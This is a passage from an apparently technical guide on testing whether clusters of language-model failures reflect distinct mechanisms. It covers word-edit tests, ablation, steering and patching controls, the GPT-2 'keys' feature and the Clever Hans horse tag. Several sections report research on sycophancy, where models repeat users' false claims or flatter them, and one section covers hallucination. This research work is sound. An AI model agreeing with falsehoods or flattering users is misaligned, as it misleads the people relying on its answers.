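Researchers use the same idea outside language models. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of models that rely on accidental cues, describes work that generates brain scans with altered demographic traits to make a classifier rely less on those traits.

The same scoring rule should apply to edits that are expected to change a problem's cluster and edits that aren't. Goudarzi and colleagues used a different rule for each. They took 50 maths problems and wrote two paraphrases of each, along with prompts asking for different solution methods. They scored each paraphrase separately, and 70–84% stayed in the original problem's cluster in seven of the eight models, compared with 48% in Mistral-7B. But they counted a problem as shifted if any two of its method prompts landed in different clusters, which happened for 60–96%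 of problems.

These numbers aren't directly comparable, because a problem with several prompts has several chances to shift. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 72% of paraphrases did not shift, while 64% of problems did. Assuming two or three independent prompts per problem, 48–63% of problems would have shifted even if asking for a new method moved solutions no more than paraphrasing did. The same calculation for Ministral-8B gives 33–45%, but 94% of its problems shifted. The evidence that clusters follow the method is therefore strong for some of the models and weak for others.

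Edits can also show that a feature labelled as something abstract, such as reasoning, only detects a few words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) picked the 100 SAE features that best distinguished written-out reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words most strongly associated with each feature into ordinary text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this significantly raised the activation of 45–90% of the features, with a large effect for 23–66%.

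For 248 of the remaining features, a language model then searched for counterexamples by writing text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and by paraphrasing reasoning so that it no longer activated the feature. None of the 248 met the researchers' standard for a genuine reasoning feature. That standard is very strict, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find a few exceptions. Most features that are useful but imperfect would probably fail it too. Running the same search on a feature with a well-understood role would show how much the failures mean. The word-insertion test is more convincing, and a team can easily apply it to the features that distinguish its clusters.

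### The word "keys" in GPT-2

A study of GPT-2-small shows how a single word can look like an internal cause of failure. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave the model 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". A program chose the names, the place and one of eight objects at random. The model failed on 61. The researchers compared failures with successes, without clustering the failures, and found that the average activation of 146 of the 24,576 SAE features differed significantly.

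The strongest feature had an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, and its automatic label was about cryptographic keys. It was active on 42 failures and 3 successes. One of the eight objects was "the keys", which appeared in 45 sentences. The model failed on 42 of those (93.3%) and succeeded on 3, but it failed on only 7.5% of the other 255 sentences. So the feature was apparently just detecting the word "keys".

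The researchers first thought that the word activated a concept from cryptography, which then interfered with finding the name. If so, removing the feature should help. They subtracted its contribution from the layer 8 activations at every position, and the number of correct answers on the 45 sentences fell from three to two. This rules out the simplest version of their explanation. But at least nine other features separated failures from successes almost as well, so removing one may have left the same information in the others. The interference could also happen before layer 8.

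They also compared the features with the raw activations. A classifier using the top 100 features predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.927, and one using the raw activations reached 0.929. The features made the result easier to interpret but didn't improve prediction. The single "cryptographic keys" feature reached 0.839, and a rule that predicts failure whenever the sentence contains "keys" would get 0.838. They didn't test how much of the gap between this rule and the classifiers could be closed by using the objects, names and sentence templates together.

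Finally, they repeated the study with five random seeds, including the original. Each seed produced different sentences as well as different answers. The failure rate on "keys" sentences was between 75% and 93% in every run, but the cryptography feature ranked first only in the original. Three other features ranked first in the remaining runs. All three were in the original top five, so they probably detect the same word.

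Excluding the "keys" sentences reduced the number of significant features from 146 to 5, partly because only 19 failures were left. Clustering the original 61 failures would probably have produced a large, compact and highly repeatable group, with a convincing feature to name it after.

The program assigned the objects at random, so the word itself does cause failures, but we don't know how. GPT-2 may continue "gave the keys to" with "the car" or "the house". The scoring would count that as a failure, even though the model hasn't confused the two people. The researchers don't report what the model wrote instead of the name. The next step would be to read those answers, then try a small edit to the prompt, such as "gave the keys over to".

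### The tag in the horse photographs

A surface cue can also be exactly what the model relies on. The best-known example comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The researchers studied an image classifier of an older type, not a neural network, that recognised horses in a standard set of photographs. For each photograph, they divided the classifier's score among the pixels according to how much each one contributed, which gave a heatmap. They then clustered the heatmaps of the horse photographs and found four groups:

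- The classifier relied on the horse and its rider.
- It relied on a source tag, a line of text in the corner, in upright photographs.
- It relied on hurdles and other signs of a riding competition.
- It relied on the source tag in wide photographs.

About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. To check that the classifier really used it, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited it out of a horse photograph and pasted it into a picture of a sports car on a meadow:

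| | With the tag | Without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | Classified as a horse | Not classified as a horse |
| Sports car | Classified as a horse | Not classified as a horse |

In these images, the tag determined the answer whether or not a horse was present. The edits changed only the tag, so it caused the answer rather than just appearing alongside horses. The demonstration uses only two scenes, but the average heatmap for the whole class also highlighted the corner where the tag appears.

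The researchers also tested a neural network that recognised horses about as well as the first model, with an average precision of 81.6% against the first model's 80.5%. Removing the tag barely changed the network's answer or its heatmap. Clustering the photographs alone could not have shown that only the first model depended on the tag, because both models were given the same tagged photographs.

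A match between clusters and a surface property therefore doesn't show by itself whether the clusters are real failure categories. If editing the property moves an input to another cluster but the model still fails, the property is probably a confound. If the edit also stops the failure, the property is part of the cause. The number of clusters can still be wrong. Here, two of the four clusters reflected the same reliance on the tag, in photographs of different shapes.

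An earlier paper from the same group, *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), had already found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps. The clustering did find a problem in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected its heatmaps by hand. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. When the researchers changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly.

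## Intervening on the model to test for separate mechanisms

Researchers learned what the classifier relied on in the horse photographs by editing the tag and seeing how its answer changed. A team can run the same kind of experiment inside a model by turning each cluster into a direction in the activations, changing the activations along that direction while the model runs, and counting how many failures of each kind disappear. This is the most direct test of whether different computations produce the failures in different clusters.

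### From a cluster to a causal claim

A simple direction for cluster A is the average activation of its failures minus the average activation of their matched successes, scaled to length 1. If $v$ is that direction and $h$ is an activation, the team can change $h$ in three ways:

- Ablation removes the direction, which gives $h - (h \cdot v)v$.
- Steering adds a multiple of the direction, which gives $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.
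- Activation patching replaces $h$ with the activation from another run. The team can also patch only the direction, by swapping $h \cdot v$ for its value in the other run.

For example, let $h$ be (3, 4) and $v$ be (1, 0). Ablation gives (0, 4), and steering at strength 2 gives (5, 4). If the activation in the other run is (−1, 7), a full patch gives (−1, 7) and a patch along $v$ gives (−1, 4).

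Ablation sets the value along a direction to zero, which is not always neutral. If failures average 5 along the direction and matched successes average 2, ablation pushes the failures past the successes. Setting the value to 2 instead tests the direction with a smaller change.

If A is a separate kind of failure, removing A's direction should correct the failures in A but not those in B. The direction is necessary for A's error if removing it corrects those failures, and sufficient if adding it to a run that would have succeeded produces the same error.

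A direction can be sufficient to cause an error without being necessary, because the model may have another route to the same error. The reverse is also possible. For example, a model that treats every month as 30 days long has to recognise the months first, so disrupting that step would stop the error, along with most correct answers about dates. The team should therefore test every ablation on the matched successes too.

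It also matters what the model answers after the intervention. In the earlier date example, changing the answer from 46 days to the correct 47 fixes the error, but changing it to 12 only shows that the intervention disrupted the calculation.

### The double dissociation

The strongest pattern is a double dissociation, in which one intervention changes failure A but not B and another changes B but not A. The table gives invented results for three situations:

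| What is true | Intervention | Failures in A corrected | Failures in B corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanisms | Remove direction A | 60% | 5% |
| | Remove direction B | 4% | 55% |
| One shared mechanism | Remove direction A | 58% | 54% |
| | Remove direction B | 52% | 57% |
| One mechanism at two strengths | Remove direction A | 50% | 0% |
| | Remove direction B | 100% | 50% |

The last case is the easiest to misread. Suppose the wrong answer outscores the right one by a margin spread evenly from 0 to 2 in cluster A and from 1 to 5 in cluster B. Removing direction A lowers every margin by 1, which corrects half of A and none of B. Removing direction B lowers every margin by 3, which corrects all of A and half of B. A team that ran only the first intervention could easily conclude that the mechanisms are separate. The second intervention also corrects more of A than of B, which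 shows that A's failures are simply easier to correct.

The team should test each row separately, rather than use the common shortcut of testing whether the difference between the clusters changes from one intervention to the other. The shortcut can mislead when an intervention corrects nearly everything. If removing direction B lowered every margin by 4.6, it would correct 100% of A and 90% of B. The difference between the clusters would fall from 50 points to 10, and the shortcut would show a large effect even though there is still only one mechanism.

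Even a double dissociation may not reflect separate mechanisms if the directions come from a layer close to the output, where a direction may mainly make particular words more likely. Two clusters of wrong answers, one ending in "46" and the other in "48", would then respond to different directions even if the same mechanism produced both. Taking directions from earlier layers and using questions with varied answers make this less likely.

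### Controls for an intervention

Any large enough change to the activations will alter some answers, so the team needs to compare each result with a control. For steering, the control is to add random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. Random directions are too weak a control for ablation, because removing one from a vector of 1,536 numbers removes on average only 0.07% of its squared length. A fairer control is to ablate a principal component that accounts for about as much variance as the cluster's direction.

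If patching in an activation from a successful run corrects failures in cluster A, the team should also try activations from successes on unrelated questions and from failures in cluster B as controls. Akarlar ran a control of this kind by patching in activations from correct runs of other prompts.

As with the clustering itself, the team should compute the directions on one set of failures and test them on another.

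The test should also use several intervention strengths. In the example where A and B are two strengths of one mechanism, lowering the margins by 1 corrects only failures in A, but lowering them by 5 corrects every failure in both clusters. If the mechanisms are separate, intervening along A's direction should leave B's failures mostly unchanged until the model's output starts to break down.

The last control is to check that the output remains coherent and that correct answers stay correct. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong, and an intervention replaces every answer with a different option at random. It would correct about 100 of the failures but break all 700 correct answers, so counting only the corrected failures would make the intervention look effective.

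### Patches that use a dormant pathway

A patch can change the answer as predicted even though the model doesn't normally use the patched direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network of three hidden units. The first and third units copy the input $x$, and the second is always 0. The output is

$$0 \times \text{first} + 2 \times \text{second} + 1 \times \text{third} = x$$

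so only the third unit carries the signal to the output.

Running the network on $x = 1$ gives units of (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from a run on $x = 5$, along a direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the units to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would give exactly the same output. The first unit distinguishes the two inputs but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but normally never changes. Patching along the combined direction links them and creates a pathway the network doesn't otherwise use.

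Ablation doesn't reveal the problem, because removing the same direction from the run on $x = 5$ changes the output from 5 to 0, just as it would if the direction had been carrying the signal.

Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2-small's MLP layers. One seemed to encode the position of a name, even though earlier work had found that its layer contributed little to the task. They suggest splitting a direction into the part that the next set of weights uses and the part that those weights cancel out. If patching only the first part has much less effect than patching the whole direction, the original result may have come from a dormant pathway.

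Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check can reject a correct explanation. In the three-unit network, patching the third unit gives 5, but patching only the part of that direction that affects the output gives 1.8. This discrepancy appears only if the shortened vector isn't rescaled. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to length 1 would make the discrepancy larger, but the calculation then gives 5, which removes it. The misleading direction gives 2.6 without rescaling and also 5 with it, so neither version of the check can identify the right direction in this small network.

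Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The patches in MLP layers produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time, on a task the model normally gets right 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues relied on a more sensitive measure, how much a patch changed the gap between the model's scores for the two possible names. More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues think these directions reveal real facts about how the network represents information, so they don't consider them illusions.

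Whichever term is right, the practical danger remains for failure clusters. K-means separates activations by distance, whether or not later layers use the difference, so the direction between two clusters probably has a disconnected part. The danger is greatest when someone searches for the direction that changes the output most, because that search can also find a dormant part to pair with the disconnected one. Taking the difference between the clusters' averages involves no such search. Makelov and colleagues also consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem. Patching the whole component is a useful further check, and a much larger effect from one direction within it than from the whole is a reason for suspicion.

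### Why redundancy can hide a mechanism

Ablation can also miss a mechanism that exists. Suppose two components can each produce the 30-day error. Removing either one corrects 5% of the failures, but removing both corrects 80%. A team that tested the components one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that some components are normally inactive and take over only when another is ablated, so the backup may not be visible in the original activations.

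Redundancy may also explain why removing the cryptography feature from GPT-2 didn't help. An ablation without effect is therefore weak evidence against a category, particularly if the team removed only one direction at one layer and one token. Teams can address this by ablating groups of similar components together and also running a sufficiency test.

### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to separate related failures by intervention. It studies two forms of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, and in sycophantic praise, it flatters the user. The paper compares both with genuine agreement, in which the user's claim is true. It uses only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral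 prompt, which excludes errors from ignorance.

The researchers labelled these behaviours, so the study doesn't test whether clustering would have found them. They computed a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the average activation of examples without it from the average of examples with it. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07.

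They then steered along each direction on questions they had not used to compute it. The table gives the change in the target behaviour, followed by the largest change in either of the others, in percentage points averaged over layers:

| Model | Steering sycophantic agreement | Steering genuine agreement | Steering praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
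| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The evidence for separating praise from sycophantic agreement is good. In three models, the researchers steered each behavior upwards, and each rose mostly without the other, even though both had room to rise. This is also the less surprising result, because flattering someone and repeating a false claim are visibly different outputs.

The evidence for two kinds of agreement is weaker than the table suggests. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so genuine agreement could not rise and sycophantic agreement could barely fall. The researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single mechanism for agreeing would give the same results, because strengthening it would increase agreement only with false claims and weakening it would reduce agreement only with true ones.

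Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed the directions of the other two behaviours before steering, and the effects were still selective. This shows that part of the sycophantic direction has an effect without the genuine one, but the same limits apply to what the steering could change.

A harder test used questions about popular misconceptions. Before steering, the model agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its outputs and with true ones in 6.2%. Steering sycophantic agreement changed it 4.5 times as much as the other behaviours, and steering genuine agreement changed it 2.9 times as much as the others. This is better evidence because neither behaviour started at its limit, but the second ratio is just below the 3 that the researchers had required for selective steering in the main experiment.

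When a user kept pressing a false belief, the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, and the genuine direction 0.02 turns earlier. Their effects on how often the model changed its position were more similar, at +0.14 and +0.10. Agreement may therefore have separable parts, but these results don't rule out substantial overlap.

### One direction and two kinds of agreement

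Buchan's (2026) design in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* avoids the limits of the main agreement experiment because both kinds of agreement started high and could fall. He presented Llama-3-8B-Instruct with opposite opinions on the same topic, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats", and classed the topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with both more than 60% of the time. For established facts, such as the Earth being round, he measured agreement with the true statement.

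He then steered the model away from agreement, using the difference between its average activations when it disagreed and when it agreed. Agreement fell by 89% on sycophantic topics and by 14% on true statements, from similar starting points of 93% and 96%. On a subset of items, random directions produced a gap of 7 points between the two kinds of agreement, compared with 75 for the real direction.

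The gap persisted at several strengths. At strength 1, the model still agreed with 33% of the sycophantic items and 78% of the true statements. At strength 2, it agreed with 9% and 72%, respectively. At least 88% of its answers remained valid up to strength 2, but fewer than 68% were valid at strength 4, so results at that strength would be weak evidence about agreement.

The static geometry didn't explain the gap. The main directions of variation differed between the two kinds of agreement, with a similarity of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. But the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. Buchan suggests that the gap comes from how the effect of steering spreads as the model generates its answer, or from individual attention heads whose signals are mixed together in the residual stream.

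A simpler possibility is that the model agrees with facts by a larger margin. Similar agreement rates don't show that the margins are similar, because even large differences in margin barely change rates near 100%. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of agreeing, $\log(p/(1-p))$, by 5 on every item. An item that starts at 4 falls from 98% agreement to 27%, while one that starts at 10 stays above 99%. The same mechanism could then produce both results, acting more strongly in one case than the other. Buchan notes that his measure of sycophancy may reflect how shallow the model's agreement is.

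He tested only one direction, so the data can't show a double dissociation. That would require a second direction that reduces agreement with facts without changing sycophantic agreement. The result shows that two sets of activations can occupy different regions even when one intervention affects both.

The results also depended on the prompt, which originally told the model to answer as a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, sycophantic agreement was only 5% before any steering. Steering at strength 1 then reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3 points under the casual prompt. A team comparing two failure categories therefore has to use the same style of prompt for both, or it may mistake the effect of the prompt for a difference in mechanism.

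### Three modes defined by system prompts

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) clustered activations from Gemma-2-9B-it. They gave the model 948 situations with social pressure to agree, each under four system prompts. One prompt was neutral, and the others described a warm personality that seeks harmony, one that flatters to win approval, and one that fears conflict. For each situation, they subtracted the activation under the neutral prompt from the activation under each personality. K-means clustering of these differences recovered the three personality groups perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index of 1.000.

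This shows that the activations contain information about the system prompt, which is unsurprising when each group has its own prompt. Subtracting the neutral run removes the effect of the situation but leaves the effect of the prompt's wording. A useful control would be to test several paraphrases of each personality prompt. If paraphrases of the same personality also form separate clusters, the method is detecting the wording.

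The researchers tested sufficiency by adding each personality's eight main directions at layer 18 to runs with the neutral prompt. On average, this recovered 98% of the behavioural shift for flattery, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. The effect was fairly consistent across situations for flattery, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, but varied widely for the other two, with standard deviations of about 230 points. The average for conflict avoidance was 153% with four directions and 12% with 16.

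Removing the directions had little effect. The researchers measured necessity as

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{ablate}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}}}$$

where each KL term measures how much the intervention changes the probabilities of the next token. The three interventions are removing the personality's directions, removing random ones and setting the whole layer to zero. The score never exceeded 7%.

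Jain and colleagues conclude that the model encodes each mode redundantly, which is plausible, but there are two other reasons to expect a low score. First, they removed the directions only at the last token in one layer, so later layers could still get the personality from the system prompt. Second, the score compares the effect with that of wiping out a whole layer, which is so destructive that 7% of that effect could still be a meaningful change.

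The sufficiency test might not distinguish between the modes, because all three personalities share a component that accounts for about 40% of the variance in their activation shifts. Adding any personality's directions might therefore make the model more sycophantic in general. To show that the modes are separate, the researchers would need to add the flattery directions and check that flattery increases more than warmth or conflict avoidance. They note that they have not yet shown that the directions can move a response from one mode to another.

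They also ablated 96 attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Of these, 26 affected the warm mode at least 1.5 times as much as the other modes, and none was selective for flattery or conflict avoidance. All six heads they list individually for layer 22 affected the warm mode most. The warm mode may simply be easier to disturb, as in the example of one mechanism at two strengths.

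Some of the heads they call redundant may not be backups either. Ablating heads 10 and 11 of layer 22 together had an effect of 0.004, while their separate effects added up to 0.019. Ablating at least one of the heads alone therefore had more than twice the effect of ablating both, which suggests that the two partly cancel out. If they were backups for each other, the joint effect would be larger than the sum. The ten most important heads did show that pattern for flattery, with a joint effect 1.5 times the sum of their separate effects.

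To check whether the system prompts caused the groups, Jain and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios without any personality description, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral. A probe trained on the resulting activations distinguished the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each mode had a different kind of scenario: a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, a chance of reward, or a hostile person who might retaliate. The probe could have distinguished the kinds of scenario without detecting any difference in how the model came to agree.

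Transfer from the original prompts is more informative. A probe trained on the personality prompts scored 35% on the new scenarios at layer 18, where guessing gives 33%. After the researchers standardised each dataset separately, accuracy rose to 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22, the best of the six layers. So the two datasets share some structure, but that structure could just be a general difference between warmth, reward and threat in the text.

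### Clustering by meaning and attribution together

Another approach is to build an estimate of the mechanism into the clustering and then test the clusters by intervention. Cho and colleagues sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They represented each answer by its meaning, using a text encoder, and by the attributions of features in the question. They then looked for the clustering that minimises

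$$H(C) + \beta\gamma D_{\text{meaning}} + \beta(1-\gamma) D_{\text{attribution}}$$

$H(C)$ is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which increases as the answers spread over more clusters. The two $D$ terms measure how far answers are from their cluster centres in each view. A larger $\beta$ allows more clusters, and $\gamma$ sets the weight on meaning.

The algorithm splits a cluster only if the weighted distances fall by more than the entropy rises. Suppose a cluster holds 40% of the total weight. Splitting it into equal halves raises the entropy by 0.4 × 0.69, or about 0.28, so the split has to reduce the weighted distances by more than that.

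The two views gave quite different clusters. With similar entropy, and with $\beta$ = 1 and $\gamma$ = 0.5 for the joint method, the average distances were:

| Clustered by | Distance in meaning | Distance in attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning only | 0.13 | 42.1 |
| Attribution only | 0.18 | 29.5 |
| Both | 0.18 | 9.2 |

Oddly, clustering by attribution alone does worse on attribution than clustering by both. This is probably because the single-view methods use k-means, which minimises squared distances, while the joint method minimises the absolute distances reported in the last column. The comparison therefore favours the joint method. The mismatch between the first two rows is more reliable evidence, since both come from k-means.

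With equal weights, attribution determines nearly all of the clustering. Compared with putting all the answers in one cluster, the joint solution reduces the attribution term by about 4.8 and the meaning term by only 0.04.

In one example, the model was asked who sang "If god was one of us?" and invented many different artists. With three clusters, the groups differed in style, such as whether the answer put the song title in bold or described a band at length, while the artists' names varied widely within each group. A team studying failures could easily have reported these groups as three mechanisms of hallucination.

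Cho and colleagues picked the most central answer in each cluster and the five or ten features with the largest attributions to it. They varied the strength of the intervention from −1, which removes features that support the answer, to +1, which doubles them. They then measured how the scores of the words in the cluster's answers changed relative to the average score over the whole vocabulary.

At the same settings, the correlation between strength and score was 0.33 for the joint clusters, 0.15 when a random answer from the same cluster replaced the central one, and −0.02 for clusters based on meaning alone. At full strength, the joint method lowered the score by 1.80 when removing features and raised it by 0.63 when amplifying them.

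The effect also appeared in answers that were not used to define the direction. In a cluster of answers about production funding, amplifying the central answer's features raised other answers' scores by 0.598 on average, compared with 0.068 when amplifying a randomly chosen answer's features. In a second cluster, the figures were 0.239 and −0.011. These are two illustrative cases, but they suggest that a central example represents its group better than an arbitrary one.

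The results are stronger evidence that amplifying the selected features is enough to raise the scores of a cluster's answers than that each cluster has a separate mechanism. The researchers selected the features because they appeared to support those answers, so amplifying them should raise the scores if the estimates of their effects are reasonably accurate. The score compares a cluster's answers with the whole vocabulary rather than with other clusters' answers, so an intervention that helped every cluster equally would do just as well. To test for separate mechanisms, the team would apply each cluster's intervention to all the clusters and check whether the largest effects fall on the diagonal of the resulting table, where each intervention is applied to its own cluster.

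### When steering doesn't correct the failure

Steering often fails for reasons unrelated to whether the categories are real. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. The effects varied greatly, and many models showed no improvement or got worse, even after tuning the settings. Failing to steer one model is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism doesn't exist.

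An average effect can also hide cases within a model where steering moved the behaviour the wrong way. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. Steering was more reliable when the individual examples implied similar directions and when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the average direction. A team can measure both before steering, and should report both the average effect and how many failures moved the wrong way.

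Braun also found that different prompts gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, and that these directions worked about equally well. Two clusters with different directions may therefore still share a mechanism, which weakens a common argument for separate mechanisms.

The clearest example of a failure that researchers could detect but not correct comes from medical exam questions. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts. It labelled wrong answers to these questions "overthinking" if the reasoning was longer than 200 tokens, which nearly all of it was. A probe distinguished these failures from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class, so the signal was real but modest.

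Liu tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 questions, varying the direction, layer and strength, and none reliably improved accuracy. One of the main methods changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. He argues that 29 results near zero make a real improvement of 2.5 points extremely unlikely. This overstates the evidence, because the attempts used the same questions and many used closely related directions, and a small benefit remains possible.

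The interventions did change the model's behaviour. In three conditions that Liu examined in detail, 38% to 56% of answers changed. The same code also steered the model's tendency to refuse requests, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation.

Removing the overthinking direction corrected 131 wrong answers but made 177 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy by 3.6 points. Removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. About 88% of the overthinking direction overlapped with the general difference between right and wrong answers. Liu suggests that the model may use the same direction for correct reasoning, or that the failure signal is mixed with information the model needs.

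Liu tried a more flexible intervention, training a small non-linear network to move the activations of overthinking failures towards those of correct answers. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points. The failure was therefore at least partly correctable, although adding a fixed direction had not worked.

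## Testing whether the categories predict anything new

A failure category can be useful before anyone finds the computation behind it, as long as it helps someone predict something. Three predictions matter most:

1. Which new questions the model will get wrong.
2. How a failure will behave: whether it recurs on another try, how confident the model is, and whether rewording the question corrects it.
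3. Which remedy will fix it.

The team should test the categories on questions it held back from the clustering, and assign each question to a category before looking at the outcome. To test whether the categories predict which questions the model will get wrong, the team also has to include questions the model gets right and use activations recorded before the model answers.

### Beating the labels the team already has

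A category predicts something new only if it improves on predictions from information the team already had. To check, the team fits one predictor on the known labels and another on the same labels plus the category, then compares their errors on the held-back questions. The questions must be held back because the predictor with the category never looks worse on the data used for fitting, even if the category is random.

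A common score is the log loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. A lower score is better. In the earlier example of 400 questions about law and cooking, the model gets 35% wrong, and predicting a 35% chance of failure for every question gives a log loss of 0.647. Predicting from the clusters alone lowers it to 0.555, and predicting from the topic alone lowers it to 0.499. Adding the clusters to the topic leaves it at 0.499, because each topic has the same failure rate in both clusters.

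Suppose instead that the law questions split evenly between the clusters and fail 80% of the time in one and 40% in the other, while cooking questions fail 10% of the time in both. Topic alone still gives 0.499, but topic and cluster together give 0.456. With 400 held-back questions, the improvement has a standard error of about 0.014, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The known labels should include anything easy to measure, such as topic, template, question length and the probability the model gives its answer. Akarlar's clusters would probably fail this test, since his prompt categories predicted hallucination better than the clusters. If a continuous measure such as the model's confidence predicts the outcome as well as the category does, the category may only be dividing a continuum into parts.

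### Testing remedies as an interaction

The strongest practical evidence for a set of categories is that they respond differently to remedies, because that changes what an engineer should do. (A reported difference in treatment response was likewise the most useful claim about the depression biotypes.) The test needs at least two remedies, each tried on every category. Suppose the team has 100 separate failures in each cell and finds these correction rates:

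| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy A | 60% | 30% |
| Remedy B | 30% | 60% |

The quantity to test is the difference of differences:

$$D = (p_{A1} - p_{A2}) - (p_{B1} - p_{B2}), \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where the sum runs over the four cells and $n$ is the number of failures in each. Here $D$ is 0.30 − (−0.30) = 0.60 with a standard error of about 0.095, which is overwhelming evidence of an interaction. If remedy A had fixed 50% and 40%, and remedy B 45% of each, $D$ would be 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.10. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.29, so the study couldn't tell whether the categories matter. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10 would take about 770 failures per cell.

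If the team tries both remedies on the same failures, the four cells are no longer independent. It should then subtract one remedy's outcome from the other's for each failure and compare the average of these differences across the categories.

The table also shows how much it helps to choose the remedy by category. If the categories are equally common, applying remedy A to every failure fixes 45% of them, while matching the remedy to the category fixes 60%. In the weaker example, matching raises the rate only from 45% to 47.5%.

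A large $D$ doesn't always justify sorting the failures. If remedy A fixes 90% of category 1 and 40% of category 2, while remedy B fixes 30% and 20%, $D$ is 0.40, but A is the better choice for both. Category 1 may also contain easier failures, since both remedies fix more of it. Neither explanation fits the table above, because each remedy is better for a different category and neither category is easier for both remedies.

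A known label such as topic can also explain why a remedy works better on one category, as when remedy A looks facts up in a legal database and category 1 is mostly law questions. The team should therefore let each remedy's effect vary by topic before adding the categories to the analysis. It should also try the remedies on correct answers, because in use nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong.

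### Missing knowledge and errors despite knowledge

The best-studied pair of categories separates errors the model makes because it lacks a fact from errors it makes despite knowing it. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, labelled errors this way in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each trivia question six times, once taking the most probable answer and five times sampling at a low temperature, which makes the output less random. If all six answers were wrong, they labelled the model as lacking the knowledge. If all six were right, they asked again with a changed prompt and counted a wrong answer as an error despite knowledge. For example, Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful answers.

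The changed prompts included requests for accuracy, invented personas, a story about two students written with typing errors, and examples with wrong answers. With these prompts, the model made errors on 4–24% of the questions it had answered correctly six times.

The remedy was to add an instruction to be factual and precise. It corrected 9–51% of the errors despite knowledge, depending on the model, dataset and prompt, but only 0.8–3.2% of the missing-knowledge errors. Part of this gap comes from how the errors were labeled. Every error despite knowledge came from a question the model had answered correctly six times under a slightly different prompt, so many changes to the prompt might have restored the right answer. Adding a sentence unrelated to accuracy would be a useful control. Simhi and colleagues expected missing-knowledge errors to need outside information, but they tested only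 the instruction, so their results can't show an interaction between error type and remedy.

They also trained linear classifiers on the model's internal states to classify answers as correct or as one of the two kinds of error. Accuracy was around 50% for most prompts and 60–70% for the prompts with wrong examples, compared with 33% for guessing. The states therefore contain some information about these categories, but not enough to sort individual errors reliably.

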